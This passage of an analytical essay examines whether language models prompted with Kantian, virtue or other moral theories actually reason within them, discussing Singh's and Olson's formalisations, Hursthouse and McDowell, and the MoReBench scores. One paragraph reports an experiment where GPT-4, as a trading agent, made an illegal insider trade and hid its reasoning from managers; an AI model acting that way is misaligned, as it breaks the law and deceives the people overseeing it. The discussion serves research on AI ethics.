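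Researchers in machine ethics have tried to avoid such uncertainty by writing Kant's theory in formal logic. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways for a machine to apply the categorical imperative. It could deduce actions directly from facts, use common-sense reasoning that allows it to withdraw a conclusion when it learns more, or deliberate the way people revise their beliefs to keep them coherent. *Deontological Machine Ethics* objects that the simplest kind of consistency test might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. A machine would find the contradiction in "I will make a lying promise to get money" only if it also knew how lenders react to liars.

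*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) tests maxims in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. Each maxim consists of a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when the agent acts on it and not otherwise, and the system prohibits any maxim that would stop being effective if everyone adopted it. From the assumption that nobody believes a statement that everyone utters falsely, Isabelle proved that lying is wrong. It also proved that joking is permissible, because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it.

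Singh's program passed all eight of Singh's tests of faithfulness to Kantian ethics, while an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two. Singh used the tests to guide the program's development, so passing them is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would otherwise be. The program also proved that lying to the murderer is permissible, which Singh presents as Korsgaard's solution. But according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions about what the murderer believes, and Korsgaard's argument depends on them. The program therefore reached Korsgaard's verdict but not for her reasons, a distinction also used for language models.

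In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tried to represent the reasoning more fully by adding rules for causes and for what a rational agent must will. Olson proves by hand that making false promises, murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone are all wrong, and the logic distinguishes contradictions in conception from contradictions in the will. Because the logic applies to an act together with its purpose, it can also permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient without a special exception to a rule against harm.

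The proof about false promises relies on the premise that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. Taken literally, this premise means a single false promise anywhere ends all trust in promises. The borrower's own lie would then be self-defeating even if nobody copied it, and imagining everyone doing the same would add nothing to the proof. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional violations and hopes to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

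Both projects leave out the step that made the charity example difficult, which is turning a situation into a maxim. Singh's program needs a person to do this, and Singh calls automating it an open problem. Olson also takes the maxim as given, and warns that the logic might permit a murder if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. A language model could now write the maxim in seconds and pass it to a program like Singh's. That would solve the practical problem, but the verdict and its faithfulness to Kant would still depend on which facts the model included.

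### When compliance is what the company wants

A company may instead want its AI system simply to follow the rules, and there are good reasons for that. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) documents agents that get around rules when under pressure to finish a task. It also describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, working as a trading agent, made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its managers and then hid its reasoning from them. Strong prohibitions in the system prompt made such deception less common but didn't eliminate it. A system that tests every policy against its own idea of the moral law could also make mistakes, or let a persistent customer talk it out of a good rule.

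Simple rules can even improve performance. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compared simulated agents that had an assigned task and could also rescue victims, sometimes by entering hazardous areas. When entering a hazard carried a penalty, a "Deontic" agent that always avoided hazards completed 81% of its assigned tasks, while an agent that ignored moral considerations completed 73%. An agent that combined the rule with utilitarian reasoning also broke no rules, and it rescued more victims than agents that used only one of the two.

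These are reasons to want compliance, and a developer who wants it can write "follow company policy". Calling that instruction deontological is inaccurate and can mislead people. A buyer might expect a "deontological" assistant to refuse to lie to customers, when its prompt requires it to lie if that is company policy. A researcher who found such assistants deceiving people might blame deontology, when the cause was obedience to bad rules. The developer could add an exception for policies that require deceiving or coercing someone. The instruction would still leave out most of Kant and Ross, but a system that followed it wouldn't charge the broadband customer a fee that doesn't exist.

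## Virtue ethics: asking a model to do what a virtuous person would do

Many virtue ethicists would say that quoting a customer a cancellation fee that doesn't exist is wrong mainly because an honest support worker wouldn't do it. Utilitarians and deontologists can value honesty too, but they define it in terms of something else, such as good results or reliably doing one's duty. Virtue ethicists treat virtue as basic and use it to explain other moral ideas.

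### The theory behind the instruction

Most modern virtue ethicists follow Aristotle, for whom honesty involves more than telling the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an honest person also prefers honest friends and colleagues, and is distressed when someone close to them deceives people. A fully virtuous person returns a lost purse without struggling against a wish to keep it, while someone who returns it after such a struggle has only continence, or strength of will.

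Full virtue also takes practical wisdom, which usually comes only with years of experience. Kind children often hurt the people they mean to help, because they don't yet know what benefits people.

Aristotle placed each virtue of character at a mean between two vices. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between meanness and extravagance. The mean is whatever a practically wise person would choose in the situation, not a compromise between the available options. The charity's director, for example, would still be breaking the promise if they split the donor's gift between the library and the clinic.

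In the most common modern version of the theory, virtues are the traits people need for *eudaimonia*, which philosophers usually translate as "flourishing" or "happiness". People can be wrong about whether they are flourishing. Someone might feel content with a life of luxury and still be wasting it. Acting virtuously is part of flourishing, not just a way to achieve it.

### Who counts as virtuous

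Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, lays out the theory in three steps:

1. An act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances.
2. A virtuous person is someone who has and exercises the virtues.
3. A virtue is a character trait that human beings need in order to flourish.

Hursthouse calls the first step "purely formal" because it gives no guidance until someone fills in the other steps. A utilitarian who says only that right acts have the best consequences, without explaining what makes consequences good, gives no guidance either.

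The one-line prompt by Huang and colleagues, which tells the model to take the actions that a virtuous person would take, includes step 1 but not the other two, so it is compatible with almost any list of virtues. Wang and colleagues' list included obedience, and by that standard an agent that obeyed its employer in everything would be acting as a "virtuous" agent would. A critic could object on the basis of step 3, since it is doubtful that people need to be obedient to live well. Step 3 also raises the question, which the prompt doesn't address, of whether a machine should have the virtues of a good human life or different ones.

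A test with exactly one correct answer per case would penalise some responses that are faithful to Hursthouse's account. She allows that two virtuous people may face the same choice, act differently and both be right. For example, one might take her father off a life-support machine while the other keeps hers on. There may also be circumstances that no virtuous person could have got into, in which no act is right.

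### Circularity and virtue words

Virtue ethics defines right acts as what virtuous people do, which would be circular if it also defined virtuous people as those who act rightly. According to Hursthouse, it instead defines them by their virtues, and the virtues by what people need in order to flourish. The virtues include ways of feeling and reacting as well as ways of acting. Hursthouse leaves open whether explaining flourishing would make the theory circular again, since that explanation may itself rely on ideas about right action.

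This reply works for the whole theory but not for a prompt that contains only step 1, because a model given that prompt has to rely entirely on its training for what a virtuous person is.

Hursthouse also argues that virtue ethics gives people rules they can follow without having to imagine what an ideal person would do. Every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice yields a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". The vice words are especially useful because there are so many of them, including "inconsiderate", "short-sighted", "grasping" and "hypocritical". A developer could put these rules in a prompt to direct the model's attention to particular features of a case, and a researcher could check whether the model had considered those features.

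In the charity case, secretly giving the library money to the clinic would be dishonest, and perhaps ungrateful, but building the library while patients go without treatment might be callous.

Hursthouse thinks some conflicts of this kind come from misapplying the names of virtues. Someone who wonders whether to hide a hurtful truth may need to learn that hiding this sort of truth isn't kind, rather than that honesty outranks kindness. Similarly, compassion gives the director a reason to get the patients treated, but no reason to deceive the donor. The director could be both honest and compassionate by telling the donor about the clinic and asking them to agree to the change.

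But suppose the donor refuses, nobody else will pay and patients will die. Then the two rules do seem to conflict, and the theory doesn't rank them. Hursthouse points out that deontologists have the same problem when their rules conflict, and argues that no adequate theory would make such decisions easy enough for any clever adolescent. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a developer who uses it in a prompt still gets the least help in the hardest cases.

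### Why virtue resists a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody could remove this difficulty by writing better rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A virtuous person reliably recognises what situations require, so virtue is a kind of knowledge.
2. If a complete code could express that knowledge, correct judgements would follow by deduction from the code and the facts of each case.
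3. Whatever code a thoughtful person writes, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically strikes that same person as wrong.
4. So no complete code can express what a virtuous person knows.

The knowledge in step 1 is a sensitivity to situations. A kind person notices that a friend needs comfort, and needs no further reason to give it. But a kind person must also recognise when someone's rights matter more than someone else's hurt feelings, so nobody can be fully kind without being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single complex sensitivity. If so, even an excellent list of virtues in a prompt would leave out how they work together.

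The argument depends mostly on step 3, which McDowell supports mainly by appealing to its plausibility and to Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. There is some historical evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more and more utilitarians and deontologists in the 1960s and 1970s found that they agreed on general rules but took opposite sides on controversial issues in medical ethics. Applying their rules evidently required judgement, though that doesn't prove that applying every possible code would.

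McDowell gives more attention to the objection that if no rule connects a virtuous person's judgements, they may be just separate reactions with no consistency between them. He replies with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who is told to keep adding 2, writes the expected numbers up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both the normal way of continuing and the strange one. According to McDowell, people continue the series in the normal way because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgements can depend on it too and still be consistent.

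McDowell adds that a virtuous person doesn't always weigh reasons against each other. When courage requires someone to stay and face a danger, the danger is "silenced", meaning that it gives them no reason to run away, not even one that is outweighed. An honest director, unlike a utilitarian one, might see the donor's ignorance in the same way, so that the chance of getting away with a deception is no reason to attempt it. A researcher could test this by raising the risk of discovery from 5% to 20%, which reversed the utilitarian verdict, and checking that a model prompted with virtue ethics doesn't change its advice about secrecy.

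### Whether a model needs a code

One could conclude from McDowell that no prompt can capture virtue ethics, because a prompt is only text. A developer can add more principles and examples, but examples help only a reader who knows how to extend them to new cases. McDowell thinks human pupils can do this because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A language model has never lost a friend through a lie or depended on a stranger's kindness. It might agree with wise people on every case in a test and then go wrong on an unfamiliar one, like Wittgenstein's pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004. On this view, a virtue prompt can get a model to use virtuous language but can't give it the understanding behind that language.

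Someone could also conclude the opposite, that a model trained on enough human judgements doesn't need a code. McDowell's pupils see a few cases, hear some talk about why each response was right, and go on to new cases without working out a formula. A language model has been trained on far more cases and far more talk about them. Even Delphi could tell good reasons for killing a bear from bad ones without being given a rule about bears. If training has already produced this kind of sensitivity, a prompt only has to call on it, just as telling a kind adult to "be kind" is often enough.

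McDowell's argument is about principles that people could state and apply as reasons. He accepts that there may be a physiological mechanism behind what people do. A computer calculates a model's output from stored numbers, but those numbers are not principles of that kind, so they do not make the model a code in McDowell's sense.

A better reply is that cruel and foolish people wrote some of the training material, and nobody selected Delphi's crowd workers for their wisdom. A model might learn what people usually say about kindness without learning what a wise person would notice. New and unusual cases are the best test of this, since a model can't handle them by repeating a familiar verdict. Either way, a virtue prompt relies heavily on what the model has already learned, so the same prompt could work well with one model and badly with another.

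### What people without virtue should do

Even a model that imitated a virtuous person perfectly could sometimes act wrongly, if an objection by the philosopher Robert Johnson is sound. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, reconstruct it like this:

1. Some acts are right for people who lack full virtue, although a fully virtuous person would never do them.
2. If Hursthouse's account is true, a fully virtuous person would do every right act in some circumstances.
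3. So the account is false.

Johnson's main example is a habitual liar who writes down every lie as a way of learning to stop. Keeping this record seems right, but a completely honest person would have no lies to write down. *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* (McAleer, 2010) illustrates the same problem with a temperate shopper who can safely walk down the ice cream aisle, while a shopper with less self-control should avoid it. Copying a virtuous person can also do harm. A good loser shakes hands after a squash match, but a player too angry to control himself should stay away from his opponent.

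Virtue ethicists have offered several replies. Daniel Russell accepts that the liar ought to keep the list, but he reserves the word "right" for excellent acts, and keeping the list isn't one. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, objects that the liar still needs an account of what to do. Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes that people should act on a virtuous person's reasons, even when this leads them to act differently from the virtuous person. The liar could, for example, keep the list out of respect for other people. McAleer replies that very different people can share such broad reasons. In the television series *Dexter*, for example, a serial killer who murders criminals and his sister, a police detective, share a commitment to justice.

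Van Zyl suggests that people with serious faults should focus on avoiding what a vicious person would do. Nieswandt and Hlobil object that nobody could be vicious in every way, since a person can't be both cowardly and rash about the same thing. They argue instead that full virtue includes dispositions that a virtuous person never needs to use, such as a disposition to take precautions if they become weak-willed. On this view, a liar who takes precautions against lying is doing what a virtuous person would do if they became a liar.

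The objection matters for models because they have faults that a wise adviser lacks. Models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so a model should ask to see the letter even where a wise adviser could state the terms of the gift from memory. Persistent users can also talk models out of sound judgements, so a model with access to the charity's bank account should get a person's approval even where a wise manager might act alone.

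The director may have faults too. A director who tends to find excuses for breaking promises might do best to let the trustees decide, which a fully honest director wouldn't need to do. A developer could allow for both problems by listing a person's weaknesses and asking what a virtuous person would advise them to do. Curzer (2023) goes further, arguing that virtue ethics should drop the perfect person altogether because using ideals as goals is harmful as well as unhelpful.

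### Whether one answer can show character

A model that tells the director to keep the promise has given one piece of honest advice, but a system that always favoured promises, or that guessed what the director wanted to hear, could have given the same advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of one act, or even a series of similar acts, especially without knowing their reasons. That warning would also apply to a model's answers to a thousand short dilemmas about promises, which are also similar acts.

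A model's vocabulary isn't enough to show whether it is following virtue ethics. McDowell points out that kind people needn't think of their actions as kind, and may simply see them as the thing to do. A friend in hospital would not be pleased to hear that someone had visited because a virtuous person would. An answer that discusses the donor's trust without mentioning virtue may therefore be more faithful to the theory than one full of words like "integrity" and "compassion", which models tend to use even without a virtue prompt.

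Better evidence would come from watching the model in many different situations. To study honesty, a researcher could let it work on the charity's accounts and letters for several weeks and see whether it:

- reports its own mistake when nobody else has noticed it
- corrects a false figure that makes the charity look good
- still refuses to deceive the donor when the director asks for the tenth time
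- notices, without a hint, that an old letter describes the library as a memorial to the donor's daughter.

Some philosophers doubt that even people would do well on such tests. John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued from experiments in social psychology that people don't have stable character traits. Some virtue ethicists reply that the experiments don't measure anything as complex as a virtue. Robert Adams takes a middle position, arguing that traits can be "frail and fragmentary" and still be virtues. By Adams's standard, a model that was honest in most kinds of work might have something like the virtue of honesty, despite some failures.

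The claim that a prompt can give a model a virtue is harder to defend. Virtues are supposed to be deeply settled, but a developer can delete the prompt, and the same model can play a swindler in its next conversation. The prompt seems to produce something closer to an actor's performance. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it could in principle produce a more settled disposition. Observing the model over time could show how stable its behaviour is, but not whether it has the feelings that Aristotle considered part of virtue.

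### A virtue persona as a moral assistant

*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared four moral assistant personas on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the virtue exemplar came first. A Socratic persona asked probing questions, a "guardian angel" offered empathy, and a "rational counsellor" analysed problems using both utilitarian and Kantian ideas. The virtue exemplar had instructions to combine the inquiry, empathy and analysis of the other three as the situation required.

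Each persona discussed six dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud at work. Each time, the researchers presented the problem, then expressed distress or raised an objection, then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. Raters scored the 360 resulting responses from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotion, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and relationship building. Two people rated about a fifth of the conversations together, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone.

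| Persona | Average rating | Evenness | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |

The virtue exemplar had the third-highest average rating. It won because Wu and colleagues multiplied the average by a measure of how even the six ratings were, which amounts to subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Under this formula, a persona rated 5.4 for every quality would beat one rated 7 for five qualities and 4 for the other. There can be good reasons to prefer an all-round assistant, but the virtue exemplar was instructed to be one, so the result may show only that a model can blend three styles when asked to.

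The study measured suitability as an assistant, and none of the six ratings measured fidelity to virtue ethics. One rating, neutrality, conflicts with it. For full marks, the model had to avoid making value judgements even when the user asked for its opinion, and the example of a top answer includes the statement that "value judgments are subjective". A virtuous friend would sometimes tell a person plainly that their plan was wrong. An assistant that sympathised with the charity's director, asked good questions and left the choice open could score very well without mentioning that deceiving the donor would be dishonest.

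## How well models reason within a named theory

Researchers need a standard for marking a model's answers when they tell it to reason as a utilitarian or an Aristotelian. Early studies used existing material, such as crowd workers' labels and a psychological questionnaire, but neither fitted the theories well. In 2025 researchers had philosophers write a marking scheme for each theory, and these schemes matched the theories much more closely.

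### Crowd workers' labels

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues, whose utilitarian instruction failed in the case of the roommate's internet bill, tested their prompts on three sets of short cases from an earlier project. The sets covered justice, deontology and utilitarianism, and crowd workers had written each set to a separate brief. GPT-4 judged 200 cases from each set, first with no theory in the prompt and then with each theory's instruction in turn. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched the labels.

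| Instruction | Justice cases | Deontology cases | Utilitarianism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 77.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Justice | 81.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Deontology | 77.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 75.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |

The matching instruction did best on every set, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that models can understand and adhere to moral theories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) still cites earlier work as demonstrating this for deontology and utilitarianism.

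Trying every instruction on every set of cases was a good design because it separates the effect of the right theory from the effect of thinking about ethics at all. The deontology instruction raised GPT-4's score on the deontology cases from 59.0% to 88.5%, but the justice instruction alone raised it to 77.0%, so about 60% of the improvement didn't require the right theory.

A bigger problem is that the labels don't always test knowledge of the theory. In one deontology case, someone asks a band member "Aren't you supposed to be at band practice?" and the band member replies "No because I play the trumpet in band." The excuse is correctly labeled unreasonable, but anyone who understands the conversation can see that without knowing any Kant.

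Each utilitarian case is a pair of events, and the model has to pick the more pleasant one. In one pair, the narrator plays cribbage with an elder brother, and either the narrator or the brother wins. According to the label, the narrator's win is more pleasant. A utilitarian counts the brother's pleasure equally and has no reason to prefer either outcome. GPT-4 often replied that neither event was more pleasant. These replies counted as errors, although a utilitarian could defend them, and they made up to 39% of its disagreements with the utilitarian labels.

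The instructions also resembled the brief that the crowd workers had followed. The workers had to write two events, one more pleasant than the other for the person in the scenario, and under the utilitarian instruction GPT-4 had to judge only how pleasant the result was for that person. The instruction was therefore an accurate summary of the answer key, though a poor one of utilitarianism. GPT-4's 82% may show only that it could apply a labelling rule it had been given.

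A prompt can also change a model's verdicts without making them more accurate. A small Llama 2 model rejected only 6% of the unreasonable claims in the justice set when the prompt included no theory. Adding the justice instruction raised that to 92%, but overall accuracy fell from 53% to 50% because the model went from accepting nearly every claim to rejecting nearly every claim.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the instructions on three sets of everyday moral judgements. GPT-4 matched the crowd's labels 88.9% of the time on average under the deontological instruction and 91.0% under the utilitarian one. At those rates, it must have given the same yes-or-no answer under both instructions in about 80% of cases or more, so we can't tell from most of these cases which theory it was following, if either.

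### A questionnaire about attitudes

In 2024, Huang and colleagues gave their one-line prompts to models and then asked the models to fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Psychologists designed this 30-question survey to describe how people's moral concerns differ. It scores each respondent from 0 to 5 on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Only three models answered enough questions to be scored. GPT-4o's profile changed noticeably, most of all under the utilitarian prompt. Huang and colleagues describe the change as "a strong alignment shift". Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, varied the most, with its lowest scores under the utilitarian prompt and its highest under the virtue ethics prompt. Claude 3 Haiku gave much the same answers whatever the prompt.

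The profile did shift, but the questionnaire has no answer key for a utilitarian, so the shift doesn't show whether the model moved closer to the theory. We can guess part of a key: utilitarians care about loyalty, authority and purity only for their effects, so those scores should probably fall while care stays high. But a utilitarian could still agree that children should learn to respect authority, because families are happier when they do. The survey also records only ratings, so it can't distinguish a Kantian from an Aristotelian who rates fairness just as high for different reasons.

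Mistral 7B could also have produced its profile by association. People often imagine utilitarians as cold and virtuous people as earnest, and a model that had learned those stereotypes might lower all its ratings when prompted with utilitarianism and raise them all when prompted with virtue ethics. That would fit the results at least as well as the hypothesis that the model reasoned from the two theories.

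Claude 3 Haiku's steady profile also doesn't show that the model couldn't apply utilitarianism, since it may have answered the questions as if they were about its own attitudes.

### Philosophers' marking schemes

*MoReBench*, released in October 2025, includes MoReBench-Theory, a set of 150 scenarios that tests reasoning within five theories, with 30 scenarios for each. The theories are act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two that base morality on agreement. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. David Gauthier's contractarianism holds that an act is right if it follows the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a hypothetical bargain. In the charity's case, a contractualist would ask whether the donor could reasonably reject a principle that lets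 charities secretly redirect gifts, and a contractarian would ask whether self-interested donors and charities would agree to that principle.

Each prompt combines a scenario with the paragraph defining the theory. The scenarios are divided equally among everyday dilemmas a person wants advice on, dilemmas in which an AI system has to act, and cases that draw on ethics teaching and debates.

The benchmark's 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote a rubric for each scenario, listing at least 20 criteria for a good answer. For the theory scenarios, they worked from the same paragraph the model saw and had to reason only within the named theory. A second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a nonzero weight, from +3, for something a good answer must have, to −3, for an error that ruins the answer.

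The main benchmark doesn't assign a theory, but one of its rubrics shows what the experts were looking for. In the scenario, a Himalayan expedition must choose between finishing its research and turning back because one climber has early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 2 points for noting that the sick climber is the strongest in the team and 3 for recognising that turning back could delay medical treatments that might save lives. It loses 3 for recommending that the team leave him behind. Stating any clear decision earns 3 points out of 51. The rubric therefore mainly measures whether the answer contains the right considerations, and hardly measures whether it reaches a particular verdict.

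### The score

A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, reads the thinking trace and decides whether it meets each criterion. If *p* is a criterion's weight and |*p*| is the size of that weight without its sign, then

score = 100 × (sum of |*p*| for the satisfied criteria) ÷ (sum of |*p*| for all the criteria).

An answer meets a positive criterion if it does what the criterion describes, and a negative criterion if it does not. A model's score for a theory is its average over the 30 scenarios.

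The formula printed in *MoReBench* counts each criterion as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. This would give scores from −100 to 100, but the text describes a scale from 0 to 100, and the published results fit that scale. On the main benchmark, for example, GPT-5's traces satisfied between 52% and 85% of the criteria in each of five categories, and its score was 61.3. The printed formula would have given it a little over 20.

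Suppose an expert wrote this very short rubric for the charity's decision under act utilitarianism, and a model's answer did the following.

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the welfare that the library and the clinic would produce | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Considers the loss of trust if anyone found out | +3 | No | 0 |
| Considers asking the donor to agree | +2 | Yes | 2 |
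| States a clear decision | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Treats the promise as binding whatever the consequences | −3 | Yes | 0 |

The weights add up to 12 and the answer earns 6, so it scores 50. Without the mistake about the promise, it would have scored 75. A blank answer would score 25 because it avoids that mistake. In the main benchmark's real rubrics, negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank answer would score about 10.

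The score depends on the judge's marking, which the researchers tested on 100 scenarios from the main benchmark. The judge agreed with an expert slightly more than a second expert did. This is reassuring for criteria such as whether an answer mentions the donor, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can distinguish a Kantian objection from a concern about consequences phrased in Kantian language, because the experts kept that test's rubrics neutral between theories.

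### Results for the five theories

The researchers tested 14 models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based their main conclusions on the thinking traces but also scored the final answers.

| Theory | Traces: average | Traces: lowest to highest model | Final answers: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 44.6 to 75.4 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3 to 79.0 | 76.0 |
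| Contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3 to 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 to 74.7 | 73.5 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 to 72.2 | 68.8 |

*MoReBench* notes that models' scores vary widely on virtue ethics and contractarianism, but they vary just as widely on act utilitarianism. The pattern the paper describes appears only without Google's three Gemini models, which have the lowest scores on all five theories. The other 11 models range from 51.4 to 74.7 on virtue ethics and from 52.6 to 72.2 on contractarianism, but only from 64.0 to 79.0 on act utilitarianism and from 67.6 to 75.4 on Kantian deontology. Excluding Gemini narrows the gap between the average scores for Kantian deontology and virtue ethics only slightly, from 7.9 points to 6.9.

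Gemini's low scores probably reflect what Google discloses more than how the models reason. Developers of closed models usually release a summary of the thinking trace instead of the trace itself. Gemini's summaries contain many remarks about planning, such as how to structure the response or communicate it, and few of the arguments that a rubric rewards. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 for its trace but 74.6 for its final answer, which was slightly above the average for all the models. The summaries seem to have made adequate reasoning look poor, although Handoko, Siegel and Lee of Scale AI, in a 2026 article about *MoReBench*, worry that a summary can make poor reasoning look better than it was.

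Scores also differ less between theories in the final answers, where virtue ethics is only 3.9 points behind Kantian deontology and slightly ahead of contractualism. Contractarianism is last on both measures, so the evidence of a weakness is more consistent for it than for virtue ethics.

Length complicates these comparisons, because a longer text has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The two Claude models wrote the shortest final answers, averaging under 3,000 characters, and had the lowest overall scores, about 64 and 65. The other 12 models averaged over 4,000 characters and scored between 72 and 79. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since GPT-5 scored highest with the shortest answers of those 12.

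The researchers also report a length-corrected score, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. On the traces, GPT-oss-120b falls from 68.2 to 41.4, and the larger Qwen3 model, which wrote much more, falls from 73.6 to 16.7. The correction is severe because a text twice as long has to satisfy twice as many criteria to get the same score.

### What the statistical test covers

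The researchers tested whether the differences between theories could be due to chance, using a mixed-effects analysis that allows for some models scoring higher than others overall. For the traces, the effect of theory was significant (F(4, 52) = 19.71, p < 0.001). In follow-up comparisons of each pair of theories, models did significantly better on Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism.

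The degrees of freedom in brackets match an analysis of 70 averages, one for each of the 14 models under each of the 5 theories, which would have 5 − 1 = 4 and (14 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 52. The test is therefore good evidence that the differences between theories hold across models given these scenarios and rubrics. Because averaging removed the variation between scenarios, the test isn't evidence that the differences would hold with other scenarios.

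That variation matters because the researchers drew a separate sample of 30 scenarios for each theory, and the virtue ethics sample may have been harder. If, for illustration, scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios, an average over 30 scenarios would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 3.9. The 7.9-point gap in the traces would then be about two standard errors, which is borderline, and the 3.9-point gap in the final answers could easily be chance.

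The rubrics differ between theories too. A Kantian rubric might reward an answer for asking whether everyone could act on a principle and whether it treats anyone as a mere means, and a model can produce those phrases in almost any case. A virtue ethics rubric might reward noticing a detail of the case, such as that the library was a memorial to the donor's daughter. If so, the lower score would come partly from a stricter rubric. Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by giving models the same 30 scenarios under all five theories. They could also mark each answer against the other theories' rubrics. If an answer written as a Kantian also scored well on the utilitarian rubric, that would suggest the criteria were too general to identify a theory.

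*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) provides evidence that the wording of a rubric can matter more than any of these differences. The experts who wrote the main benchmark's rubrics were told to include only points that most good answers would make, not points from a single line of argument. The critique found that 44% of the criteria broke this rule, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The largest gap between theories in the traces is 9.2 points. The same rule applied to the theory rubrics, but the critique examined only the main benchmark, so it is unclear how many of the theory criteria break it.

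A score in the fifties isn't necessarily poor. To check the main benchmark, the researchers asked experts to write arguments of about 500 words at the level of a trained philosopher. One group argued for one option in each of 30 scenarios, and another group argued for the opposite option. The two groups' arguments averaged 53 and 55. The models' traces, which were often longer, averaged 55.0 on that benchmark. The virtue ethics score of 58.0 can't be compared with what a competent person would achieve, because there is no similar figure for philosophers writing as Aristotelians.

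### Newer models

All 14 models date from 2025, and in March 2026 the *MoReBench* website still showed "coming soon" in place of a leaderboard. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had them write rubrics for the main benchmark instead of answering its scenarios. The best models' rubrics contained 89% of the considerations in the human ones. This suggests that recent models can identify what matters in a dilemma when they have no theory to follow, but it doesn't show how well they would follow Aristotle's or Gauthier's theory.

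Scoring traces may also become less useful. *Notes on MoReBench*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a benchmark that rewards explicit statements will reveal less and less about how they reach their decisions. The 2025 results give some support for this, because the largest model in a family often scored below a smaller one on the main benchmark. The researchers suggest that large models skip steps that small models have to spell out.

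### How much of the failure is measured

The experiment measured how many of the philosophers' criteria the models' reasoning traces satisfied, and traces for virtue ethics and contractarianism clearly scored lower. Inferring that models reason worse within those theories assumes that the scenarios and rubrics were about equally demanding across theories.

*MoReBench* goes further and says that models "show partiality" towards utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. But a model can reason better within a theory without favouring it, just as a student can do better in an exam on Kant than in one on Aristotle without being a Kantian. To measure partiality, researchers would have to give models scenarios without naming a theory and see which theory's reasons they used. The paper suggests that models are partial because academic writing discusses these two theories more and because training on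 people's preferences indirectly favours them. These explanations are also guesses, since the experiment didn't vary either factor.

The results can't show how much the prompt contributed, because every model received both the theory's name and its definition. None was scored with the name alone or with no theory. Models might have easily met the virtue ethics criteria without any mention of Aristotle, or the definition might have raised their scores considerably. Xu and Sun compared a name with a definition, but only for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, the theories on which models did best here.

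The scores are also weak evidence of whether the reasons in a trace produced the decision. The researchers tested this on 30 scenarios from the main benchmark by replacing three models' traces with arguments written by experts. The models changed their decisions 81% to 92% of the time when the new argument favoured the option they had rejected, compared with 1% to 10% when it supported their original choice. The text in a trace can therefore change a model's decision, but a model writing its own trace might still settle on an answer first and then find Aristotelian reasons for it. Each theory scenario appeared in only one version, so the benchmark can't detect this by changing a relevant fact, nor can it detect contradictions caused by rewording a question.

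For virtue ethics, the reasoning traces fell an average of 42 points short of a perfect score, while the final answers fell 26.5 points short. This suggests that over a third of the apparent failure came from grading traces, some of them only summaries, instead of answers. If the theory rubrics share the fault found in the main benchmark, a good part of the remaining shortfall may be due to the rubrics rather than the models.

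## Why prompted models depart from the theory

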